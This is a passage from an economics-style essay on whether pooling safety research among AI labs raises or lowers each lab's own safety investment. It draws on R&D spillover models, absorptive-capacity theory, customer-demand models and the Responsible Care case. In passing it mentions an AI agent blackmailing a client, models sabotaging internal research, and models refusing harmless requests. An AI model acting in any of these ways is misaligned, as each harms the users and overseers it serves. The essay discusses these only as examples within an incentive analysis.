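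Firms are also less willing to share when they set budgets separately. *Disclosure Policy, and Competition and Cartelization in R&D* (2004) describes an earlier model in which firms with identical products choose how much to reveal. They reveal nothing if they set budgets separately but everything if they set them jointly, because they then count a gain to one as a gain to both. The profit of 13.3 from sharing alone is therefore hard to reach without an enforceable agreement.

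### Do two labs' findings add up?

The two models give different results when firms both share everything and set budgets together. In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, each firm spends 16, twice what it spent alone with no spillovers. In Kamien, Muller and Zang's, each firm spends half as much as before. The results differ because the models combine two laboratories' work in different ways.

Suppose that spending $1 million cuts a laboratory's unit costs by 1, and that the cut grows with the square root of the money spent. A single laboratory that spends $2 million then gets a cut of 1.41. If two laboratories spend $1 million each and share everything, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin add the two cuts together, so each laboratory's unit costs fall by 2. Kamien, Muller and Zang add the spending before calculating the cut, so each laboratory's unit costs fall by 1.41, the same as for the single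 laboratory.

The first model, which adds the laboratories' results, assumes that they never discover the same thing and lets them avoid diminishing returns by splitting the work. In *Modelling imperfectly appropriable R&D via spillovers*, Amir (2000) calls this model "of questionable validity for large spillover values", which are the values at which it predicts that joint budgets raise research. Hinloopen doubts that the objection changes much, and the threshold of one half holds in both models. But the objection matters a great deal for own safety investment, because the models lead to opposite conclusions about whether a firm spends more after sharing than before.

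Safety research probably includes both kinds of work. Probes for different kinds of deception add up much as in the first model, but the second is more realistic if two labs both try to build the same general detector. Dakhlia, Menezes and Temimi (2004), in *The Role of R&D Technology in Asymmetric Research Joint Ventures*, conclude that running two laboratories is wasteful if money spills over, but that both should be funded if results spill over and enough of them reach the other laboratory.

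They also show that the most profitable division of research between two identical firms can be unequal. One lab might then do most of the work while the other's own investment fell, even as total spending rose. Labs could also do both joint and private research, however. *The Allocation of Resources to Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D* models firms that do both and finds that the two reinforce each other. With two firms, joint research makes up between 20% and 80% of the total.

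### Cutting duplicate projects

In all of these models, research is an amount, so more of it always means more progress. *Research Joint Ventures* (Brunner, Letina and Schmutzler, 2024) also lets firms choose which projects to fund. In its model, only one of many possible approaches will work, nobody knows which, and some cost more to try than others. A firm that spends more than its own budget has to borrow at interest.

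Suppose exactly one of ten approaches to a safety problem will work, each is equally likely to be the right one, and they cost $1 million, $2 million and so on up to $10 million. Two labs have $14 million each. If they work separately, each borrows $1 million and tries the five cheapest approaches for $15 million. Together they spend $30 million and have a 50% chance of finding the answer. If they plan the work together and try each approach only once, they can fund the seven cheapest for $28 million without borrowing. Each lab then spends $14 million instead of $15 million, and the chance of success rises to 70%.

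Brunner and colleagues conclude that total spending can be a misleading measure of how likely a discovery is. They show that even when competition is fairly strong, a venture can make discovery more likely without raising total spending, as long as borrowing is expensive enough and the firms' combined budgets are large enough. When competition is weak, a venture raises the chance of discovery even without financial constraints, but total spending may rise or fall.

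Ventures can also make discovery less likely. When competition is strong and money is cheap, each firm working alone will spend heavily for a chance to be the only one with the innovation. A venture removes that incentive because both members get whatever it finds. It may therefore fund fewer approaches than the two firms would have funded separately, and still be profitable because it costs less.

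Large AI companies may be able to raise money easily, but the budget in this model can also represent researchers' time or laboratory capacity, with outside help available at a higher price. A lab with few people who can train good probes would benefit from not assigning them to a problem that another lab is already solving. To avoid that duplication, the labs have to share plans before the work starts. Results published afterwards come too late for those two labs, although they can stop a third from repeating the work.

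### From production costs to accidents

D'Aspremont and Jacquemin described their analysis as very partial, and it concerns the cost of making a product. Whether it carries over to safety research depends first on whether a safer lab sells more. In their model, a firm that receives useful findings produces more cheaply and sells more, so its next cost reduction applies to more units and is worth more. Hinloopen shows that this makes the firms' research strategic complements above the threshold.

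Accident models such as the one by Gordon and colleagues have no such link, because a breach costs the firm the same however much it sells. In their two-filter example, setting budgets together raised spending only to 4.8, well below the 9 each firm spent before sharing.

A similar link could exist for AI. Suppose hospitals will only use a model that makes a harmful error in at most one of 10,000 consultations, and a lab's model makes one in 1,000. A rival's findings help the lab bring the error rate down to the limit, and its model starts to handle a million consultations a year. Cutting the error rate by another tenth would now prevent ten harmful errors a year, whereas before it would have prevented none because the hospitals weren't using the model. If the lab pays for those errors, through lawsuits or lost contracts, it has more reason to invest in safety. But the same increase in use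 that can raise the lab's safety investment also exposes more people to the risk, and the model now makes 100 harmful errors a year in these hospitals.

The effect of joint budgets would also depend on how visible safety is to customers. If hospitals choose between labs by error rate, each lab has a reason to outspend the others. A joint budget could end that competition and reduce spending, as it does for research when spillovers are low. Labs have little reason to compete on work that customers never notice, such as checking whether a model would sabotage research inside the lab, so joint budgets would probably raise spending on it above what labs choose when they only share results.

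Even so, labs setting a joint budget would consider harm to the public only to the extent that they had to pay for it. In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, too, firms with joint budgets do less research than would be best for society.

To set budgets together, labs would also need permission and a way to check on one another. Antitrust law limits how far rivals can plan budgets together, partly because research ventures can provide cover for collusion. Sovinsky's evidence from computer, telecommunications and oil-refining firms supports that concern. Shared ownership can have an effect similar to joint planning, without an agreement between the firms. López and Vives (2017) found that competitors with more overlapping ownership do more research if spillovers are high and less if spillovers are low.

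The models assume that each firm does the research it agreed to do. But a lab could meet an agreed safety budget by relabelling product work as safety work, so the other labs would need to see what work the money paid for.

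## Why using others' findings takes research of one's own

In the models so far, a firm can use other firms' findings without doing any work. Kamien and Zang called such findings "manna from heaven", but few real findings are that easy to use. *Mapping The Two Faces Of R&D* (Griffith, Redding and Van Reenen, 2000) repeats an example from Arrow. During the Second World War, Britain gave the United States its plans for the jet engine, and the Americans needed ten months just to redraw them for their own use. If a lab needs researchers of its own to use what its rivals share, joining a pool gives it a reason to keep them, and perhaps to hire more.

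Cohen and Levinthal modeled this in *Innovation and Learning* (1989). They assumed that firms do research partly to make discoveries and partly to build absorptive capacity, the ability to learn from competitors, universities and government laboratories. They showed that spillovers may encourage research, though economists had expected them to discourage it.

### A second return on research

Applied to two labs' safety work, their formula is

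$$S_1 = x_1 + \gamma(x_1)\,(\theta x_2 + T).$$

As before, $S_1$ is the first lab's safety level, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the two labs' own investments, and $\theta$ is the spillover rate. $T$ is useful knowledge from outside the industry, such as university research. The new variable, $\gamma$, is the first lab's absorptive capacity, which is the share of the knowledge available from outside the lab that it can use. It ranges from 0 to 1 and rises with the lab's own research.

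One more unit of the lab's own research therefore adds

$$1 + \gamma'(x_1)\,(\theta x_2 + T).$$

The 1 is what the lab discovers for itself. The rest is outside knowledge that was already available but that the lab couldn't use before. This second part grows as others share more.

Suppose a small research team would cost a lab $2 million a year and make discoveries worth $1.5 million. The team would also let the lab use a tenth of what its rivals share. If the rivals share findings worth $3 million, the team is worth $1.8 million, so the lab doesn't hire it. If they share findings worth $10 million, the team is worth $2.5 million, so the lab hires it.

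More sharing doesn't always have this effect, because outside findings can also leave less harm for the lab's own work to prevent. If they raise each researcher's added output by 30% but halve the loss that each unit of output prevents, the return on a researcher falls by 35% and the lab has reason to cut its team. An older concern is that a firm's findings will strengthen its competitors. Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, conclude that the incentive to learn is most likely to outweigh this concern when learning is difficult and when a rival's progress does little damage to the firm's profits.

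### Easy findings and hard ones

If anyone can use a finding without special expertise, a firm's own research doesn't help it use that finding. A shared test suite such as Petri is close to this case. A lab with 100 safety researchers may interpret the results better than a lab with five, but either can run the tests. A ready-made filter is similar, at least until the lab has to adapt it.

Interpretability results are much harder to use. Google DeepMind's team found that published probe designs failed on Gemini's long prompts, and developed new ones. People who had never trained a probe might not even have noticed the failure. If a rival publishes ten more such methods, a lab gains very little from them unless it has a skilled team.

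According to Cohen and Levinthal, knowledge can be hard to absorb because it is complex, depends on earlier findings, comes from people who were working on a different problem, or is partly unwritten. A fast-moving field also takes more staff to follow. Much AI safety research has several of these features.

When findings are hard to use, a firm has another reason to do its own research. Its competitors also struggle to use what it discovers, so it keeps more of the benefit.

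But difficulty can help only up to a point, because a larger team won't make an impossible-to-use finding usable. Leahy and Neary (2007), in *Absorptive capacity, R&D spillovers, and public policy*, work this out in a general model where difficulty runs from 0 (effortless) to 1 (impossible). The table applies a formula they take from Kamien and Zang to two identical firms that disclose everything. The return on a firm's own research is 1 when that research brings only the firm's own discoveries. The effective spillover is the value to the firm of one more unit of its rival's research, relative to one more unit of its own.

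| Difficulty of using the rival's findings | Return on own research | Effective spillover |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 1.19 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.20 |
| 0.75 | 1.19 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 |

The effective spillover falls very quickly as difficulty rises. At a difficulty of 0.25, a firm can still use three quarters of its rival's research. But if the rival does one more unit of research and the firm does no more itself, the firm's usable knowledge grows by only 0.56. A unit of the firm's own research now adds 1.19, more than twice as much.

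In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, joint budgets raise research only when the spillover rate is above one half. Even if two firms disclose everything, their effective spillover falls below one half once the difficulty of using each other's findings passes about 0.23, and joint budgets would then reduce research. Leahy and Neary conclude that absorptive capacity weakens the case for encouraging research joint ventures, even when members share all their information. This objection is weaker for safety work that doesn't affect sales, because the threshold is zero for firms that don't compete for customers.

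Their analysis also implies that when rivals find it hard to use a firm's discoveries, the firm keeps more of the benefit of its research, so spillovers cause less underinvestment. That difficulty does not reduce harm to the public, which is a separate problem.

### When learning helps a competitor too much

Suppose one lab builds a team to learn from a rival. Everything the rival discovers now does more to help a competitor, so the rival has a reason to do less research, and the team ends up with less to learn from. Grünfeld (2001), in *Meet Me Halfway but don't Rush*, added this problem to d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, in which research lowers the cost of a product. In his version, a firm that does an amount $x$ of research can use a share

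$$\frac{ax}{1+ax}$$

of its rival's findings, where $a$ measures how much the firm's own research helps it learn. Without any research, it can use nothing.

The next table is for $a=1$. Market size is the gap between the most any customer would pay and what a unit costs to make before any research. The last column uses d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's formula to show how much research the firms would do if they could use the same share of each other's findings without needing research of their own to do so.

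| Market size | Research with no spillovers | Research when firms must learn | Share of rival's findings used | Research if that share came free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.30 | 56% | 0.64 |
| 5 | 4.00 | 4.20 | 81% | 2.54 |
| 10 | 8.00 | 6.84 | 87% | 4.72 |
| 20 | 16.00 | 11.46 | 92% | 8.90 |
| 100 | 80.00 | 44.49 | 98% | 41.23 |

Moving from secrecy to openness raises each firm's research by 62% in the smallest market and lowers it by 44% in the largest. In Grünfeld's equations, the turning point comes when each firm can use about 83% of the other's findings, whatever the value of $a$. Beyond that, a firm has little left to gain from getting better at using the other's findings, while nearly everything it discovers helps its competitor.

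At every market size, though, the firms do more research than they would if they could use the same share of others' findings without doing their own research. Grünfeld proves that this holds for any spillover mechanism in which a firm's own research helps it learn from others. But the firms don't always do more research than they would under secrecy.

If some findings are usable without effort, the turning point comes at a smaller market size. A pool that shares finished tools along with research results is therefore more likely to reduce its members' research. Grünfeld also finds that joint budgets raise research only if firms can use more than 62% of each other's findings, compared with 50% in the original model. The threshold is higher because a firm's research now helps it both through its own discoveries and through what it learns from others, so it does more damage to the competitor.

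Frontier labs would be towards the bottom of the table, because they sell to a very large market and already have strong research teams. But the fall in research there comes from competition for customers. If one lab learns from another how to check whether a model would sabotage internal research, the lab that shared the method probably loses no sales, so that competition gives it no reason to do less research.

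### Research that rivals cannot use

A firm can also protect itself by choosing research that is no use to anyone else. In Kamien and Zang's (2000) model, two firms choose how specialised their research will be, then how much to spend on it, then how much to produce. According to Bae's summary in *R&D Spillovers with Endogenous Absorptive Capacity* (2016), if findings would otherwise leak, both firms choose research so specific to themselves that the other can't use any of it. They choose broad research only when there is no leakage.

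For example, a lab might build its monitoring around details of its own models that it keeps secret. It could then publish the general method at little risk, because a rival would have trouble getting it to work. A pool that counted the papers its members contributed would still give the lab full credit. But the lab would also learn less from its rivals, because in Kamien and Zang's model, a firm with completely specialised research learns nothing from its rival.

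In *Business Strategies Towards the Creation, Absorption and Dissemination of New Technologies*, Wiethaus (2005) found that competing firms may instead choose identical approaches. Each can then learn as much as possible from the other, so neither has to outspend the other and both cut their research. He also showed that Kamien and Zang's model has such an equilibrium. If labs agree to use the same safety methods, they may therefore be doing it partly so they can spend less.

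These models treat learning as a by-product of research, but a firm could also pay for it separately. Hammerschmidt (2009), in *Absorptive Capacity*, divides a firm's research into inventive work, which makes discoveries, and absorptive work, which helps it use other firms' discoveries. As spillovers grow, firms do less inventive work and more absorptive work, and their total research may rise. Bae uses a similar division and finds that the total falls, because firms cut inventive work by more than they add to absorptive work.

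The two agree on how firms change what they do. After joining a pool, a lab might keep the same safety budget but move half its staff from looking for new problems to adapting other labs' solutions. If every member did that, the labs would have less and less to share.

### Evidence from American firms

Cohen and Levinthal tested their theory on 1,719 business units in 318 American manufacturing firms. They compared each unit's research spending from 1975 to 1977, as a percentage of its sales, with a survey in which managers of research laboratories rated how relevant various sciences were to progress in their industry. They assumed that basic sciences such as physics and chemistry are harder to apply to a firm's needs than applied ones such as metallurgy, because they had no direct measure of how hard the knowledge was to use.

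If the theory is right, useful knowledge from basic science should lead firms to do more research of their own than useful knowledge from applied science, and the results fit this. Each extra point of relevance on the seven-point scale went with research spending 0.189 percentage points higher for a basic science and 0.080 points lower for an applied one. Computer science was an exception among the applied sciences, with an effect similar to that of some basic ones. The authors suggest this is because the field was advancing so quickly, which would make it harder to follow.

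Cohen and Levinthal's results for spillovers between competitors are more directly relevant to pooling. They used managers' ratings of how well patents, secrecy and other methods protected their innovations, and treated weak protection as a sign of large spillovers. Spillovers discouraged research less in industries that relied more on basic science. When they looked separately at the four industry groups with enough data, research rose with spillovers in two of them, chemicals and electrical equipment, though both results fell just short of significance under one of their statistical methods. They don't regard this as a direct test of the model, but it suggests that the incentive to learn sometimes outweighs the discouraging effect of spillovers.

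They also found that spillovers discouraged research more in concentrated industries, where a few firms make most of the sales. This is less promising for frontier AI, which is such an industry. The data are half a century old, and because they compare different industries at one time, they can't show what happens when a particular group of firms starts to share.

### Evidence from catching up

Griffith and her colleagues looked at productivity instead of research budgets. They followed 13 manufacturing industries in 12 developed countries from 1970 to 1992 and measured how far each country's industry was behind the world leader. An industry that is further behind has more to learn. If research helps it learn, the same amount of research should raise its productivity growth by more. In their equation, the return on research is

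$$\rho + k\,\ln\!\left(\frac{A_F}{A_i}\right),$$

where $A_F$ is the leader's productivity and $A_i$ is the follower's. The first term, $\rho$, is the return from innovation, and $k$ measures how much research helps with catching up. The second term is zero for the leader and $0.69k$ for an industry half as productive. Griffith and colleagues found that both $\rho$ and $k$ were positive and statistically significant, and the result survived many changes in how they measured productivity. The journal version, also called *Mapping the two faces of R&D*, reports that both effects are large enough to matter economically.

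The study supports the idea that using others' knowledge takes research, but it doesn't show that firms do more research when more knowledge becomes available. It also covers whole national industries, so it can't show how much research any single firm needs to do.

Other researchers have questioned even the first part. Kneller and Stevens (2003), in *Absorptive Capacity and Frontier Technology*, studied nine industries in twelve developed countries over almost the same period. They found that how efficiently a country used the best technology depended on its workers' education and skills, but the evidence that it also depended on research spending was less robust. Skilled people may matter more than the size of the research budget. *R&D/Returns Causality* points out that some firms may be better at research, and so do more of it and get more out of it. Once the analysis allows for those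 differences, absorptive capacity no longer has a statistically significant effect.

### How large a team a lab needs

Even if a lab needs a research team to learn from others, it may not need a big one. In Grünfeld's formula with $a=1$, the first unit of research lets a firm use half of its rival's findings, and the second raises that to two thirds. The tenth raises it only from 90% to 91%. If a lab already employs hundreds of safety researchers, hiring more would do little to improve its ability to learn from others, and it might learn almost as much after letting some go. The incentive to learn therefore probably does more to stop a lab from closing its safety team than to make it expand a large one.

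A lab with almost no team has the opposite problem. Cohen and Levinthal argue that a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never get back in, which they call lockout. It has fallen behind on the knowledge it would need to catch up, and it may not recognise an important discovery. In *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*, Aghion and Jaravel similarly argue that countries close to the frontier benefit from new knowledge, while those that can't absorb it fall further behind. If a country's absorptive capacity is low enough, more outside knowledge may not strengthen its incentive to invest.

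This is consistent with the finding that those further behind benefit more from doing research. A small lab may stand to gain the most from each researcher it hires and still hire none, because it can't judge what they would contribute or can't afford enough of them to make a difference.

Pooling research results may therefore give the most help to the labs that need it least. That is a serious drawback when safety depends on the least careful lab. Finished tools are more useful to weaker labs, but they are also the contributions most likely to replace a member's own work. A pool might do best to give tools to labs that can't yet do the research and detailed results to those that can.

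Cooperative research ventures tend to drift towards easier work. Cohen and Levinthal cite studies finding that ventures were more common in industries with mature technology, and that those set up to do basic research came under pressure to focus on short-term goals. They attribute this to members avoiding work whose results would be expensive to use. They warn that in fast-moving fields, taking part in a venture is only part of the cost of benefiting from it, because each firm also has to invest in its own ability to use the results. If labs budget only for membership, they may end up sharing mainly the knowledge that takes the least work to use.

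### If AI does the learning

AI systems could reduce how much of this work needs a research team. An agent might read a rival's paper, rewrite the code for the lab's own model, train the probe and report whether it works. Petri's auditor and judge models already do something like this for testing.

In Leahy and Neary's model, such agents correspond to a lower difficulty of using other firms' findings. When difficulty falls from 0.75 to 0.5, the return on a firm's own research rises from 1.19 to 1.25, because findings that were nearly useless to it become worth learning from. As difficulty falls further, the return declines, and it is back to 1 when learning takes no effort. Better AI tools could therefore strengthen labs' incentive to do their own research at first and weaken it later. For simpler methods, the incentive may weaken from the start.

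Rivals would have the same tools, so a lab could no longer count on its results being hard to copy. It would keep less of the benefit of each discovery, and the old problem of spillovers would return, worse than before. Agents still couldn't pick up know-how that a rival never wrote down. Labs that wanted to reduce that gap could share their code and records of failed attempts.

Cheaper learning also need not shrink a lab's safety budget. The same agents would make the lab's own discoveries cheaper, and it might respond by attempting many more. Testing a rival's method on a large model would still use computing power, which counts as the lab's own investment just as salaries do, so a lab could cut its safety staff and still spend as much as before.

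The change could be largest for labs that never had much of a safety team. An agent that can adapt a published detector would give them some of the absorptive capacity they lack, without years of hiring. They might still do little research themselves, but they would be able to use the findings that stronger labs share.

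## Customers, rivals and a reputation that all labs share

A lab may also invest in safety because it expects customers to care. Gordon and colleagues found that sharing security information lowers investment, but Gal-Or and Ghose later found that it raises investment, partly because of customers. In their model, a more secure firm sells more, and information from a rival makes the firm's own security work cheaper.

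### When customers reward security

Two competing firms decide how much to invest in security and what share of their security information to reveal to each other, from nothing to everything. They then set their prices. Each firm sells

$$q_i = a - b_1p_i + b_2p_j + B_i.$$

A firm loses sales when it raises its own price, $p_i$, and gains some when its rival raises $p_j$. The closer the two products are as substitutes, the larger $b_2$ is. $B_i$ is the effect of security on sales:

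$$B_i = t_i - \alpha t_j + d\,t_js_j - g_i.$$

The firm's own investment, $t_i$, reassures customers, while the rival's investment, $t_j$, draws some of them away. But if the rival reveals a share $s_j$ of its information, customers trust the firm more, because they expect it to learn from the rival. The last term, $g_i$, is the leakage cost, the sales a firm loses because the breaches it admits to may become public.

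Firms worry about such leaks. In 2003, Next Generation Software Services accused CERT, a government-sponsored reporting centre, of passing its reports to third parties, and stopped working with it. In the model, the leakage cost rises steeply enough that neither firm reveals everything.

A firm that shares information bears the leakage cost, and its rival's customers are the ones who feel safer. The firm still has a reason to share, because a rival with more demand charges more, which lets the firm charge more too. Gal-Or and Ghose call this the strategic effect, as opposed to the direct effect on the firm's own sales. For example, if $a=10$, $b_1=1$ and $b_2=0.5$, both prices start at 6.67. If one firm's information adds one unit to its rival's demand, the rival's price rises to 7.20 and the firm's own to 6.80. The firm's profit rises from 44.4 to 46.2, before any leakage cost.

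The strategic effect is stronger when the products are closer substitutes. With $b_2=0.9$, the same information is worth 5.2 to the firm that reveals it, instead of 1.8. Gal-Or and Ghose conclude that firms in more competitive industries share more and invest more. Part of this result comes from their demand equation, though. Raising $b_2$ alone also enlarges the market, so prices start at 9.09 instead of 6.67, whereas closer substitutes would normally lower prices.

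Sharing and investment are strategic complements in this model. When one firm does more of either, the other does more of both. A firm whose customers feel safer sells more at a higher price, so each additional customer its security attracts is worth more. A firm that has invested more also has more information to share.

The next table separates the two reasons for investing more. It uses the first set of numbers above, with each firm revealing half of its information, and leaves out leakage and customers who switch to a safer rival. The cost of investment is $2t_i^2$. In the last two rows, sharing divides this cost by $1+0.1\,t_js_j$. Where customers respond to sharing, $d=1$.

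| | Investment per firm | Cost per firm |
|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 2.16 | 9.3 |
| Sharing reassures customers | 2.86 | 16.3 |
| Sharing makes investment cheaper | 2.50 | 11.1 |
| Sharing does both | 3.67 | 22.8 |

Either reason is enough to raise investment. In Gordon and colleagues' model, by contrast, a partner's findings leave less harm for the firm's next dollar to prevent. Gal-Or and Ghose assume, without testing, that a partner's findings make the next unit of security cheaper and that customers reward that unit as much as the one before.

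More investment in their sense also doesn't have to mean more spending. They note that $t$ can stand for the level of security a firm reaches, and shared information lets a firm reach any given level for less money. A lab that paid \$10 million to reach a level of 10 might reach 12 after joining a pool and pay only \$9.6 million, so its safety would rise while its own safety spending fell. Spending rises in the table, but it could fall with a different cost function.

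The result also holds only if a firm doesn't lose too many customers when its rival becomes safer. If customers saw membership of a pool as a bad sign, the firms would share nothing.

Gal-Or and Ghose found an exception when security costs grow with sales. A lab that has a second model check every answer pays for that check each time somebody uses its product. If it reveals a cheaper way to check, its rival's cost per answer falls and the rival can cut its price. This gives firms less reason to share than if sharing lowered only fixed costs. If the effect is large enough, more sharing by one firm leads the other to share less. Cheaper checks also raise the profit on each sale, which encourages investment, so investment could rise or fall. A test that a lab runs once before release avoids this problem because its cost doesn't depend on how many people use the model.

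### What customers can see

Customers can reward a lab's safety only if they can see it. Trout thinks ordinary users can judge the everyday reliability of chatbots fairly well, because reviewers and public benchmarks report how often models make things up. Users know much less about what labs do with their data, or about the risk that a chatbot will slowly reinforce someone's delusions. Safety is harder to judge for businesses that build a model into much of their work, because doing so can have far-reaching consequences that are difficult to foresee.

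Rare failures are the hardest to judge. Suppose one lab's model does something seriously harmful once in 10 million uses and another's once in 20 million. The first is twice as dangerous, but a company that uses a model a million times a year has a 90% chance of seeing no such failure that year with the first and a 95% chance with the second. It can therefore learn almost nothing from its own experience about which model is safer.

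Customers can compare models' capability much more easily than their safety. If one model fails at a coding task, a customer can try another the same afternoon. But if an AI agent blackmails a client, a rival lab will struggle to prove that its own agent never would. The client may then give up on AI agents altogether, and the rival would lose business because of another lab's failure.

This gives each lab a reason to want the others to be safe. A lab can share safety findings without helping its rivals win its customers, which isn't true of its capability research. But for the same reason, rivals get part of the benefit of any safety work it pays for. If safety failures are this hard to attribute, labs will probably share readily but still invest too little.

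The argument doesn't fit all safety work. Users find a model that refuses harmless requests as frustrating as one that can't carry them out, and anyone can show one model refusing what another will do. A lab that fixes this gains customers, and it loses that advantage if it shares the fix. How much this matters depends on how much of labs' safety work is of this kind. The share was probably larger when chatbots mostly answered questions. Labs now also work on deception and sabotage by AI agents, which customers rarely see.

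Hidden differences in safety can also be made visible to customers. Testers can run a tool such as Petri on several labs' models and publish how often each one misbehaves. Trout describes another way, in which insurers and AI vendors promise to cover customers' losses. Customers who can't judge a model's safety could then compare the cost of insuring different models, though the insurance products Trout reviews cover only small and medium-sized accidents.

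If customers could see safety more clearly, each lab would have more reason to invest in it, but also more reason to keep its methods to itself. If pooling made every lab equally good at something customers can compare, no lab would win customers from its rivals by investing in it. Gal-Or and Ghose's result would still hold if the improvement brought enough new customers to the industry. If labs mostly win customers from one another, pooling visible safety work would probably reduce investment.

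### Who invests when many firms use one model

Many of a lab's customers are companies that build products on its model and lose money when it goes wrong. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a single lab that supplies several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use its model as a chatbot. The lab first chooses how much to invest in safety and then bargains with each firm over a fee. The firms can add their own safety training before they compete for customers. Accidents directly cost only the firms money, so the lab gains from safety only through its fees.

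Each firm wants a certain amount of safety training in total and adds whatever the lab hasn't supplied. A firm that wants 100 units adds 70 if the lab's work is worth 30, and 40 if the lab's work is worth 60. The firms' investment falls as the lab's rises, but the total never falls. Because the lab's work helps every firm, a lab with enough customers may do so much that the firms add nothing.

Tsoy finds that competition generally leads the firms to invest more than would maximize their combined profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from the others, so each has a reason to outdo the rest. But competition also lowers the firms' profits, which can reduce total investment.

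The lab may invest too little in safety. For example, extra safety work might cost it \$6 million and save ten firms \$1 million each. If the lab can collect only half of those savings in fees, the \$5 million won't cover the cost, and the lab won't do the work. Together the firms would pay the full \$6 million, but each bargains separately, and only after the lab has decided what to spend. In the economic model, the lab also invests more when it charges a subscription than when it charges for each use, because usage fees lead the firms to use its AI less.

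Tsoy's model has only one lab, so it can't show what pooling would do. With several labs, one whose AI caused fewer accidents could charge more for it. If that lab shared its safety method, its rivals' AIs would save customers just as much, and it would probably lose the higher price. Tsoy also deliberately leaves out catastrophic risks and considers only smaller failures, such as toxic answers or unqualified advice.

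### A reputation in common

When people can't tell AI labs apart, they judge them as a group. Every lab then benefits from the group's good reputation whether or not it helped earn it, and Trout expects careless labs to free-ride on careful ones.

Suppose six labs share equally in any business the industry loses. A new safeguard would cost \$3 million to develop, and each lab that used it would save the industry \$5 million in expected losses. A lab that kept the safeguard to itself would get back only a sixth of \$5 million, so it wouldn't develop the safeguard. If it could give the safeguard to the other five for free, the industry would save \$30 million and the lab's share would be \$5 million, which is more than the development cost. Pooling would then raise the lab's own safety investment, because the lab would benefit from making its rivals safer.

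Free-riding would still be a problem, because the other five labs would get the same \$5 million without paying. If the safeguard cost \$10 million, no lab would develop it alone.

There is good evidence that one firm's failure can hurt its competitors. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, by Barnett and King, cites Jarrell and Peltzman's 1985 study of car and drug recalls, which found that when Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more on the stock market than the company making the recall. The study also found that a drug recall lowered the share prices of the company's competitors by about 1%.

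A shared reputation can also give firms a reason to keep quiet. Trout describes how the owner of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant sued the manufacturer after the 1979 accident there. When damaging information about both companies began to come out in court, other nuclear operators pressed them to settle. Labs might similarly share an embarrassing finding with one another and agree to keep it from the public. Sharing it could still make their models safer, but the secrecy would weaken the customer pressure that gives them a reason to invest in safety.

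### What happened in the chemical industry

In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of chemical companies everywhere. American companies responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that their trade association made a condition of membership. Members had to follow more than 100 management practices and could trade advice at workshops. They set their own targets, assessed their own progress, and faced little risk of punishment. By the time of the first major study, the association hadn't expelled anyone for failing to comply.

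King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* compared members with other chemical firms, using government records of toxic emissions from about 3,600 plants owned by some 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. The study weighted emissions by toxicity and judged each plant against others of its size and type. The firms that joined tended to be larger, better known and dirtier than similar firms.

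Members didn't improve faster than non-members, and may have improved more slowly. In the basic comparison, they fell behind by 0.045 points a year, on a scale where one point is roughly a standard deviation in plants' emissions. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms, but that test relies on the few firms that joined or left during the period.

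King and Lenox also found that after the programme began, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by only about 2. This gap remained when they controlled for lasting differences between firms. One explanation they offer is that the programme turned public attention towards companies that hadn't joined. It may also have helped poor performers hide, because membership made companies look alike to outsiders.

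The comparison could be unfair to the programme if firms joined because they were finding it hard to cut pollution. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this with data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. A company enrols all its plants together, so local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey may lead it to enrol one in Louisiana without otherwise affecting pollution there. They used such cases to separate the effect of membership from the reasons for joining. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme, at a time when pollution was falling by 4% a year on average. An earlier version of the study, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used fewer plants and found no average reduction in pollution per employee, with increases of 7–9% in some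 tests. The size of the harm is uncertain, but neither version found the improvement the programme promised.

Yet the programme seems to have protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King followed the share prices of 735 firms with chemical operations after 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000. Before Bhopal, an average accident at one firm cost others in the same line of business about 0.3% of their value within five days. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, the loss was about 1.1%, and afterwards it was negligible. They checked whether the losses had shrunk because memories of Bhopal had faded, and found no sign of it. The losses shrank because accidents at member firms did less damage to other firms' value, which suggests that the association had become better at reassuring people about its members.

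Together, these studies suggest that firms can repair a shared reputation without improving their safety any faster. Repairing it may even weaken their reason to invest, because a firm gains less from helping a rival prevent accidents once those accidents no longer do the firm much harm. A pool of AI labs could have the same effect if it reassured the public mainly by existing.

Responsible Care is an imperfect comparison. It was both a code of conduct and an arrangement for sharing knowledge, and the studies measured pollution, not what firms spent on preventing it. Because it was a response to an accident, members may have worked harder on preventing accidents than on reducing everyday emissions. King and Lenox accept that members could have done better in areas their research didn't measure.

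King and Lenox suggest that such programmes may need well-informed outsiders who can check on members and punish those that fall short. Responsible Care added outside checks, but not outside punishment, in 2005, when it made certification by outside auditors compulsory. Li, Khanna and Vidovic studied 1,136 plants between 1996 and 2010 in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* and found that certification had no statistically significant effect on accidents.

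After Three Mile Island, American nuclear operators went further and set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants, collects good practices and grades operators. An operator must belong to the institute to buy insurance from the industry's own mutual insurer, and its inspection results affect its premiums. The institute once leaked damaging information about a plant's owner to the government regulator, which can revoke licences. The leak forced out two of the company's top executives. Trout considers the institute an unusually effective case of an industry policing itself.

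Trout sees the beginnings of something similar in the Frontier Model Forum but thinks it has a very long way to go. Labs would also find such a system harder to accept than nuclear operators did. Regulation limited competition among the operators, so an inspector from another company threatened their business less.

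## How shared safety knowledge changes a race for capability

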